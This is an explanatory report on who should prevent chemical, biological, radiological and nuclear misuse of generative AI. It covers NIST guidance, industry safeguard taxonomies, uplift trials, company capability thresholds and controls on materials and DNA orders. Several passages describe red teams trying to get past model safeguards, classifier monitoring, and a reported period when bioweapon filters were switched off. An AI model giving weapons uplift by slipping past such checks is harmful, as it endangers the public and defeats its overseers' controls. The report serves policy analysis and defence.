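# Who should prevent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse of generative AI

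## CBRN misuse risk, the parties involved and the places for controls

Generative AI models produce text, code, images or molecular designs on request. Scientists use them to search the literature, plan experiments and interpret results, but the same capabilities could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Such capabilities are called dual-use. Governments, AI companies and researchers have worked for several years on measures to prevent this misuse, but they still disagree about who should take those measures and at what point.

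In a simple case, one company trains a large language model and a cloud company hosts it. A software firm builds a laboratory assistant on the model and sells it to research groups, and someone with a login asks the assistant for help with a weapon. The company that trained the model, its developer, could have kept hazardous material out of the training data or trained the model to decline. It could also have screened the conversation if the traffic still passed through its own systems. The software firm is both a downstream developer, because it builds on a model someone else trained, and a deployer, because it puts that model into a product people use. It could have checked its customers and closed the account. The cloud company could have cut off a client that broke its terms. If the user got an answer anyway, they would still need materials for the weapon, and a supplier could refuse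 the order.

None of these firms sees the whole event. The developer knows the model well but may know nothing about the user. The software firm knows its customer but little about what went into the model's training, and the supplier sees an order but not the conversation that led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, addresses this problem by examining how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments may contribute to an attack.

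### What counts as CBRN misuse risk

The US government's working definition of CBRN misuse risk comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The first is "CBRN Information or Capabilities", which NIST defines as easier access to, or synthesis of, "materially nefarious information or design capabilities" related to CBRN weapons or other dangerous materials or agents. After defining the twelve risks, the profile suggests more than 200 actions for organisations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

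NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Misuse risk therefore combines the chance that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm with the size of that harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. In a hypothetical example, a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of an event that kills a million people comes to 100 expected deaths a year, while a one-in-ten yearly chance of an event that kills ten people comes to one. So people who think an engineered pandemic is very unlikely can still rank it as the greatest risk.

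The agency's later guidance on misuse narrows the subject in two ways. It leaves out accidents, and it counts only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. The matching measurement is uplift: how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In the 2024 profile NIST reported that language models had given "minimal assistance" with biological attack planning beyond what a search engine offers. That finding concerned the models of the time and says little about those of late 2026. Nor has the agency settled how to take the measurement. It published a first draft on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24, with comments open until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses for AI.)

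### Why the four kinds of weapon differ

The four CBRN categories cover technologies that have rather little in common beyond the harm they can do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which researches pandemics and biological weapons, made this complaint to NIST in June 2024, when the profile was still a draft and called the risk "CBRN Information". Its *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* objected that the label was both too broad and too narrow. It would include general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which occurs in nature, but miss a model that runs laboratory robots or tutors a novice through the practical work. The center asked NIST to write "capabilities" instead, to separate the four categories, or to do both, because the steps an organisation can take against each are "quite distinct". The final text uses "Information or Capabilities" and keeps the four categories together.

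The four kinds of weapon differ in what an attacker would lack. For a nuclear weapon, the main obstacle is the material. Enriched uranium and plutonium come from industrial plants that few states possess and that governments watch closely, so better explanations from a model do not get a small group very far. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, demands much less skill. The main check is the licensing and guarding of the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. Chemical weapons depend on ingredients that often have ordinary industrial uses, which governments control through lists and permits, and the harm depends heavily on how much someone manages to produce and deliver. Biological agents can multiply, and some spread from person to person, so a small amount can be enough. That makes materials less of an obstacle and knowledge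 and hands-on laboratory skill more of one, so help from a model could matter more for biological weapons than for the others.

Software widens the gap between chemical and biological risks and radiological and nuclear ones. Biological and chemical design tools are specialised models trained on scientific data, and they may help with designs that a text-based model could not produce. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NIST that these tools were advancing rapidly while radiological and nuclear design tools were not arriving "at the same pace and scale". The Center said that its expertise is in biology and that it was not assessing the other three threats, so its remark about nuclear tools deserves less weight than its case for separating the categories.

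Official and industry work has also focused more on biological and chemical risk. NIST's guidance on misuse has an appendix on chemical and biological risk but none on radiological or nuclear risk, and the main industry list of safeguards covers only biology. Secrecy may explain part of this, since governments handle much nuclear knowledge in classified settings. Much of the published evidence on "CBRN" misuse concerns biology, with some chemistry.

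### The parties and what each controls

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) gives the fullest official list of the people who could act. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many purposes. The guidance sets seven objectives for organisations: identify potential misuse risk, plan to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose these practices. NIST addresses these objectives mainly to the initial developer, who has the most insight into the model's design and baseline capabilities, can reduce risk early for every later application, and decides how others first get access. The document's third section covers the other parties.

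| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Initial developer | Training data, design, testing and the terms of first release |
| Compute providers, such as cloud companies | The security of the machines that hold the model's weights |
| Model hosting platforms | Which models and datasets people can find there, and on what terms |
| Downstream adapters, application developers and deployers | Changes to the model, safeguards in the product and the setting of its use |
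| Distribution platforms, such as app stores | Which applications reach the public, and on what terms |
| Third-party evaluators and auditors | Independent evidence about models and safeguards |
| Academics and external researchers | New safeguards and ways of measuring risk |
| Government agencies | Classified threat assessment, law enforcement and society's wider defences |
| Users and the public | Reports of misuse and of flaws in models |

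Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. According to NIST, a compute provider's job is to guard the weights against theft. If the cloud company in the opening case also acts as a hosting platform, its job includes setting terms of service and monitoring for misuse. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so its developer loses most of its control over access on the day of release, and much of what the table lists in its first row moves to the fourth.

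The list covers the AI supply chain, so it omits companies that sell chemicals, synthetic DNA or laboratory equipment, including the one in the opening case. Yet in the same document, NIST acknowledges that existing measures such as controls on physical materials "may be substantially more determinative of real-world risks" than the model is. Harm usually requires a series of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them.

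Both NIST documents are voluntary guidance, written under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The Generative AI Profile is final, but the public record shows no final version of AI 800-1. NIST released a first draft in July 2024, heard from more than 70 experts, and released a second draft on January 15, 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft added the chemical and biological appendix and the material on parties other than developers. Five days after the second draft came out, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). A further order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told officials to review all agency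 actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

Comments on the second draft closed on March 15, 2025. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists its status from that day as "processing consultation", and there is no sign of a final version. Revoking the order did not in itself withdraw NIST's guidance. The agency's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the risk management framework after an update in September 2026. But AI 800-1 takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the revoked order.

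The institute that drafted it has since changed its name and its brief. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST also has not settled who should do what. After a workshop on AI incidents that drew more than 400 participants, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

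### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, which sorts safeguards against biological misuse into three levels. At the model level, developers change the model through training. At the system level, developers or deployers put filters, monitoring or restrictions around the model without changing its parameters. Societal measures are outside the AI product, in supply chains, laboratories and regulation.

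The Forum also groups safeguards into five types by what they do. Capability limitation aims to produce a model without the dangerous knowledge. Developers can use data filtering, which removes hazardous material before training, or unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge afterwards. Behavioural alignment leaves the knowledge in the model and shapes its responses, chiefly through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Both types work mostly at the model level.

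Detection and intervention typically relies on a classifier, a second model that scores requests or answers as harmful or harmless. Staff or software can also look for suspicious patterns across an account's history. Access control determines who may use a model and which of its abilities they can reach. For example, a company can block users in sanctioned countries, or it can offer trusted access, which gives looser safeguards to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Measures of both kinds are mostly runtime controls, because they operate around the model while it is in use.

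The last heading, supporting ecosystem mitigations, covers how AI companies can support other people's defences. For example, firms that make synthetic DNA can screen orders against databases of dangerous sequences, and developers can share what they learn about attempted misuse. The Frontier Model Forum noted that the law did not then require DNA orders to be screened, and that some providers did not screen them.

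The Forum then marked which measures appeared in its members' safety frameworks, the documents in which each company commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Every framework included automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, and both standard forms of refusal training (fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human preferences). Only some included data filtering, unlearning, training on feedback from other AI systems, purpose-built classifiers, abuse monitoring over time, staged release or sanctions screening. The Forum classed identity checks on users and teaching a model plausible falsehoods about weapons as experimental or only proposed.

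So in mid-2025 the leading companies had only two kinds of measure in common in their frameworks, one inside the model and one around it. A mention in a framework does not show that a safeguard works, and the Forum declined to rank the safeguards by effectiveness. In August 2026, Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, counted data filtering and access control among five current practices in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which suggests that practice has broadened. Their third level covers the tests that developers run before deployment, whereas the Forum's covers suppliers, laboratories and export controls.

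The argument for using several safeguards at once depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that three safeguards each miss one dangerous request in ten. If the misses are independent, one request in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same trick defeats all of them, the figure stays at one in ten. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends layers with "uncorrelated failure modes". This is easier to arrange when the layers are of different kinds, such as a chatbot's safeguards and a DNA company's order screening, because fooling the chatbot does not make the screening fail.

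### Preventing harm and answering for it

Responsibility for preventing an attack is separate from responsibility after one. Prevention depends on who can see the danger, who can interrupt it, and how much that would burden everyone else. Responsibility afterwards covers who must report, who faces prosecution or a fine, and who compensates the victims. Different parties may be suited to each. A small company selling an AI laboratory assistant may be best placed to notice a suspicious customer but unable to pay for a catastrophe. A prosecutor can charge the user, who is plainly guilty, but punishment does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. The two responsibilities are still connected, because a firm that expects to pay for a failure has more reason to prevent it.

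There are four main views on prevention. They can be combined, and the disagreement is mostly about which controls to emphasise. Some people hold that the main barriers lie outside the model, in the materials, equipment and practical skill a weapon requires, so suppliers, laboratories and governments should have most of the responsibility. Others want developers to act during training, because a model is less able to pass on what it never learned and the protection remains in place wherever the model is used. Advocates of runtime controls respond that the same knowledge is used in both medicine and weapons, so it is better to put controls around the model, where a company can take account of the user and change its defences quickly. Others would rely on usage policies, the written rules on what users and deployers may do with a model, and on duties for deployers, because the deployer is the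 one that knows what its users are supposed to use the model for.

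## How developers and deployers assess the risk

All four views depend on an estimate of how much a model adds to the danger. If the estimate is too high, scientists lose useful help, and if it is too low, a developer may release a model that helps someone carry out an attack. NIST sets out a procedure for making the estimate in AI 800-1 and its chemical and biological appendix. The procedure starts before training, when there is no model to test, so the developer studies models already in use with similar capabilities ("proxy models") to forecast what the new one may be able to do.

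### Threat profiles and barriers

The developer then writes threat profiles, each describing an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks where the model could help, and the harm itself. For actors other than states, NIST suggests three examples: an organised violent group with some money and perhaps access to a laboratory, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The same model may help these actors very differently, because a trained biologist already knows much of what a chatbot could explain, while a novice may learn a great deal and still fail at the laboratory work.

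States need separate treatment in a risk assessment because they have their own experts and facilities. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic adds that sophisticated users know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. A risk assessment that considers only novices would miss these users.

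For each actor, the developer asks what currently prevents an attack. Technical barriers are gaps in scientific knowledge and laboratory skill. Operational barriers include a lack of money, time or equipment, and suppliers who check their customers. Barriers can also be motivational, since a person may never think of using such a weapon, may assume it is too difficult, or may fear being caught. A model cannot provide a laboratory, but it can explain and troubleshoot, and it might make a daunting project look manageable. Tests of scientific ability do not measure that last effect, so it is easy to overlook.

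NIST recommends weighing three factors when choosing which scenarios to study closely. The first is severity, which is greatest for agents that spread between people or that doctors cannot treat. The second is the counterfactual effect, which is the marginal risk for a particular actor. Someone who could already succeed gains little from a model. The third is how likely the model is to get the actor past a given barrier. These factors interact, since removing technical barriers may help an actor little if operational barriers remain.

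Companies need help from intelligence and police agencies to judge who might attempt an attack. Even these agencies have little evidence to work from, because there have been few chemical and biological attacks.

### A marginal-risk calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose 1,000 people might consider an attack and 1% of them attempt one each year, which makes ten attempts. Without the model, 0.1% of attempts succeed, so the expected number of successes is 0.01 a year, or one a century. With the model, 0.5% succeed, which raises the expected number to 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. The model therefore adds 0.04 expected successes a year, and a safeguard that removes 90% of this added risk leaves 0.004.

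Each row of the table below changes one guess and keeps the others.

| Guess that changes | Successes a year without the model | With the model, no safeguard | Added by the model | Added risk left after the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.1% of people attempt an attack, not 1% | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| The model also doubles the number of attempts | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
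| 2% of attempts succeed with the model, not 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 0.4% succeed without the model, not 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| The safeguard removes 50% of the added risk, not 90% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The final column varies fifty-fold, from 0.0004 to 0.02, though none of the changed guesses is absurd. Multiplying by the number of deaths per success would widen the range further. Tests of a model can narrow the guesses about success, but they provide almost no evidence about how many people will try.

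The fifth row shows a weakness in marginal risk as a measure. A higher baseline makes the new model look safer, although just as many attacks succeed with it. Suppose four models are released in turn and each raises the success rate by 0.1 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, because its model adds only 0.01 successful attacks a year over its predecessor, but together the four models raise the total from 0.01 to 0.05. One remedy is to report the absolute risk as well, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for giving both figures in August 2026.

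### What each kind of test can show

Nobody can ethically test a model by having someone build a weapon, so developers use substitutes. NIST grades these by how close they come to real misuse:

1. A close match is essentially the same task that an attacker would perform.
2. A safe proxy demands the same abilities without the danger, such as making a harmless virus with similar technical properties.
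3. A subtask is one step in the chain.
4. A task may merely call on similar capabilities.
5. A task may simply be easier than the real one.

The lower grades are more useful for ruling danger out than for establishing it. A model that fails a task clearly easier than weapons work will probably fail at weapons work too, but the developer learns little if it passes. Similarly, a model's inability to help with one essential step may stop the whole project, but success at that step doesn't show that the model can help with the others. By January 2025, according to NIST, leading models often matched human experts on the easier tasks, which made those tasks much less useful for ruling danger out.

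Question benchmarks are the cheapest tests to run. They put hundreds or thousands of questions to a model and can reveal that it lacks important knowledge, but not whether a person could use its answers. A model can also answer multiple-choice questions by elimination, and it may have seen the questions in training. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a virology test where human experts averaged 22.1%. All the company's recent models beat the experts, so it now reports that test only to follow the trend. In a more demanding variant, the model writes guidance for a whole task, and experts or another model grade the result.

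In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length to look for dangerous help. They can find specific strengths and mistakes that a fixed set of questions would miss. But their verdict is a judgement, and without a comparison group it does not measure uplift. Experts also recognise wrong answers that a novice might follow. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days red-teaming Claude Opus 4. They found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, along with critical errors that would have stopped many actors.

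Uplift trials compare what people achieve with the model to what a similar group achieves with only ordinary tools. To be informative, a trial needs participants who have skills like those of the actor in the threat profile, enough time, and practice with the model. It also needs enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to worry about. NIST recommends looking closely at the best performers as well as the average, because a few very capable people may pose a significant risk even if most participants gain little. Many trials stop at a written plan, so they do not test whether anyone could carry it out.

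Laboratory studies come closest to testing whether someone could carry out an attack with a model's help. Participants perform real but harmless procedures, ideally with several attempts, since people often improve after an initial failure. These studies are expensive, and they still leave out obtaining restricted materials, avoiding detection and using the weapon. They matter most to the dispute over tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that assessments may create a false sense of security when they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier and use inadequate benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledges that experts disagree about how much this barrier matters.

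The result of any test also depends on how hard the testers try. Better prompts, extra training and scientific software can improve a model's performance, and attackers may have months to find combinations that the testers missed. NIST therefore advises developers to get the best performance they can from the model, use several kinds of test, and lean towards caution when the results conflict.

### The threshold exceedance framework

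Uplift trials are hard to compare because their definitions of novices, attacks and success differ. Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights tried to settle these terms before collecting data by specifying who could take part, which stages of an attack the plans had to cover, and how large an improvement would count (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*).

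They recruited 527 people with limited technical education and assigned each to one of the four CBRN domains. One group planned a fictional attack using only internet search, and another had a pre-release model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design made it possible to measure separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. A panel of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

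The researchers counted uplift as material only if at least one measure of quality improved in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale. Only the radiological domain met this standard. The developer then changed the model's training and content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Experts also rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 19% of cases in biology and 69% in chemistry. Yet the model gave no material uplift in either domain. A model can therefore explain a subject as well as a specialist without improving a novice's plan measurably more than a search engine would, so a developer that tests only the quality of answers may overestimate the danger.

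The study could also have missed real uplift. It required an improvement in both comparisons and corrected for the number of measures, which reduces false alarms but makes smaller effects easier to miss. NIST recommends that chemical and biological tests put avoiding missed effects ahead of avoiding false alarms. Each group had only 35 to 49 people, and the main comparison used averages, so it could hide a few outstanding plans. No one carried out a plan, so the success rates are experts' forecasts. The biological result is evidence against a large average gain in novices' written plans from one model, but it does not extend to trained biologists or later models.

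### Testing safeguards and deciding on release

Developers usually test for dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that seldom refuses. They must then find out how much protection the safeguards provide, using a different kind of red team that tries to get past them. NIST recommends giving this team at least as much information as an attacker would have, and making up for any shortage of time or skill, for instance with extra access to the model. The team's goal should be no harder to achieve than the real harm, because failure at a harder task would not be reassuring.

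Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past its safeguards and has built an automated system to search for them too. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal in October 2026 of having the system match or exceed what all the outside participants could find together. The comparison is demanding, but it cannot reveal weaknesses that both the system and the participants missed.

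Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It depends on the planned release as well as the model, because a product for a few vetted laboratories reaches fewer people than a public website. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the most the developer will tolerate, since attackers keep learning after release. The margin should be larger when the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain. In the invented example, a developer might tolerate 0.01 added successes a year and estimate 0.004, but the row with a 2% success rate and the row with a weaker safeguard each give about 0.02, twice the limit. A developer that took those possibilities seriously would add safeguards, narrow the release or delay it.

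An estimate of residual risk also assumes that the safeguards are switched on. Even a safeguard that works well in tests does not reduce the risk from conversations that bypass it. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", citing classifiers among its protections. Its next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August, disclosed a gap in the classifiers' coverage and downgraded the February verdict, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

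### What the companies' thresholds require

Leading developers tie these assessments to capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections: classifiers, access controls, continual testing of the safeguards, and security against theft of the model's weights.

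The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic would then extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and give policymakers proposals for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 and still listed the July version of the policy as current on December 2.

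GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic makes these commitments whatever its competitors do. The policy also sets more ambitious standards for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. For the higher threshold, these include security strong enough to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing the model.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set two levels for biological and chemical weapons in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats is "High" and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human help. Critical models also need safeguards during development. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, had a single CBRN level in the September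 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches that level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm. The framework then calls for tighter security and, before release, a documented case that the risk is acceptable.

The companies also use different baselines. For its "High" level, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021. For its higher threshold, Anthropic compares a model with a world limited to the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from rising with each release, which happened in the example of the four models. NIST measures marginal risk against whatever is available now, so a model could cross a company's threshold and still add little marginal risk by NIST's measure.

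Anthropic's thresholds exclude radiological and nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to obtain, though Anthropic says it is working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risk. Gupta and colleagues, however, confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. The difficulty of obtaining materials may still prevent most radiological attacks, but the finding is a reason to test whether models help with them rather than assume that such help makes no difference.

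### Safeguards when the evidence is unclear

Companies have often adopted stronger safeguards without concluding that a model is dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the need for them. In Anthropic's two-day planning trial, people using the model scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But the company gave the 63% a margin of 13 percentage points either way, a range that includes the 70% needed to reach the threshold.

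The reasoning is that unnecessary safeguards inconvenience scientists and cost money, while missing safeguards could contribute to a pandemic. OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025 when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic's judgement has since become firmer. It considered the lower threshold "likely crossed" for the newer Claude Mythos Preview, according to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary by hugobowne.

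Applying stronger protections when a developer cannot rule out a risk is reasonable, but it can weaken the incentive to find out more. Anthropic reserves its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the result could decide which protections apply. It did not run one on Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model in February 2026, because the model would get the stronger protections anyway. This policy saves money but leaves outsiders with less direct evidence about the models that matter most. No result can overturn a "cannot rule out" conclusion unless the company states in advance what evidence would change it.

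### How well companies report their tests

Outsiders can judge these decisions only if developers describe their tests properly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts. It covers six subjects:

- how the test relates to a threat
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they drew out the model's abilities
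- how the model performed
- how people or other models performed
- how the developer interpreted the results

If details would be dangerous to publish, the standard allows an independent body to examine and vouch for them. It grades only the reporting, so readers have to judge the quality of the test themselves. Its first version does not grade reports of uplift trials or red-teaming.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), by three people who helped write the standard, applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting that many. The best-documented benchmark in the Gemini report met five of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented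 one in the Claude report met 11 of 23. None of the three reports fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, gave an example question, or specified what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong.

Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. The test's makers later used a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The Gemini report left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model appeared to beat experts on three tests and to come close on three more. These reports predate the standard, so they are a baseline for judging later practice. The companies chosen were already among the most open.

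### What a deployer can assess

A deployer usually depends on such reports. A software firm that sells an AI laboratory assistant may employ no weapons experts, and it reaches the model only through a service with the developer's safeguards attached, so it cannot see what the model would do without them. If the firm tries a few dangerous questions and the model refuses them, the firm learns little about how the model would respond to others.

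The firm can still assess its own customers and the tools it has connected. NIST advises deployers to start from the developer's information and focus on reducing risk before release and monitoring misuse afterwards. NIST also classes laboratory assistance as a capability with high impact in both legitimate and harmful use, so this firm has more to examine than one selling a tool that summarises invoices. The firm can ask whether its customers need every feature, and whether it would notice a customer behaving unusually.

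A deployer needs the developer's results from capability tests run without safeguards, the conditions of those tests, and details of the protections that apply to the service it is buying. Protections may differ between services, and Anthropic exempts some customers from its classifiers. NIST recommends that developers publish the steps deployers should take.

Tools are the hardest part of the assessment. If the developer tested the model as a chatbot and the firm connects it to biological design software or laboratory machines, the developer's results may understate what the product can do. Pilot studies by the US and UK AI safety institutes found that models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could use software. The firm lacks the expertise to repeat the tests, but it can ask the developer or an outside evaluator to test the combined system, or leave the tool out.

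## The case that the main barriers lie outside the model

Leaving a risky tool out of a laboratory assistant limits what the product can do, but a customer who gets a dangerous answer anyway still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to carry out an attack. People who think the main barriers lie outside the model believe that these requirements stop far more attacks than a lack of information does, so they look first to suppliers, laboratories and governments to prevent misuse.

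### The argument from materials and skill

AI companies make part of this argument. When scientists said chatbots had given them advice on biological weapons, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). The companies have an interest in saying so, but some outsiders agree. Pearl, in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), judged that for now "reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models", but added that the technology is advancing.

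The rest of the argument concerns skill. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that in biology "skill rather than knowledge is often the primary barrier for an untrained person" (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). The biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had made a similar argument in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past weapons programmes. She argued that money and published science were not enough, because the programmes also depended on tacit knowledge and on organisations in which specialists could pass it on to one another. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and access to published science, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the 1990s caused no known deaths, although its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed more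 than a dozen people.

Someone can accept all this and still want controls on models. Romero-Severson and colleagues looked for points in the exchange between a person and a model where controls might limit malicious use. The companies that describe their models' answers as public information also say they are strengthening their chatbots' safeguards.

### Controls on nuclear, radiological and chemical materials

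Nuclear weapons fit the argument best. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. (The IAEA calls this system "safeguards", which is unrelated to safeguards on an AI model.) A separate convention requires its members to protect nuclear material from theft.

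Radioactive sources are much more widespread. The IAEA's code of conduct asks governments to license the owners and keep a register of the most dangerous sources, but it is not legally binding. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a source from an abandoned clinic, and four people died. The deaths were accidental, but a thief could exploit similar neglect. Hospitals can replace some sources with X-ray machines, which contain no radioactive material to steal.

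The Chemical Weapons Convention lists toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them. Member states must declare plants that handle significant amounts of them and admit inspectors. The system also relies on sellers to notice unusual orders. Domestic rules can lapse. The US programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against theft and attack expired in July 2023, when Congress did not renew it.

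Biology has no real equivalent of these controls. Romero-Severson and colleagues contrast fissile material, which treaties can control, with the "naturally abundant substrates" of biological weapons. Much therefore depends on one checkpoint, the companies that make DNA.

### Screening of DNA orders

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA by sending a sequence to a company. The company can check who the customer is and use software to compare the sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If the software finds a match, staff can ask what the order is for, because vaccine researchers also need such sequences.

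US rules on DNA screening have relied on federal research funding. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. In September 2026 the physician Céline Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps in US protections (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). A rule tied to research grants also does not stop a private buyer from using a company that does not screen.

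Other governments have moved in the same direction. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. An international technical standard describes how to screen, but no treaty requires companies to screen.

These gaps matter more than the share of the market they represent. If companies with 80% of the market screened every order perfectly, an attacker's chance of being detected would still be below 80%, because they can look for a supplier in the other 20%.

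### From written plans to computer tasks

If skill and materials are the main barriers, people with a model should do little better at real work than people without one. Early studies did not test this because they stopped at written plans, and their models are now long out of date. At the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 36 people of varied expertise plan a biological attack in teams, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but the differences in plan quality were not significant. Refusals also hindered the teams with models, because the researchers used public versions.

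In a study the same year, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and compared those who had a less restricted version of GPT-4 to those who had only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, participants with the model scored higher by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The gap was wider a year later in Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4, where people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as the control group.

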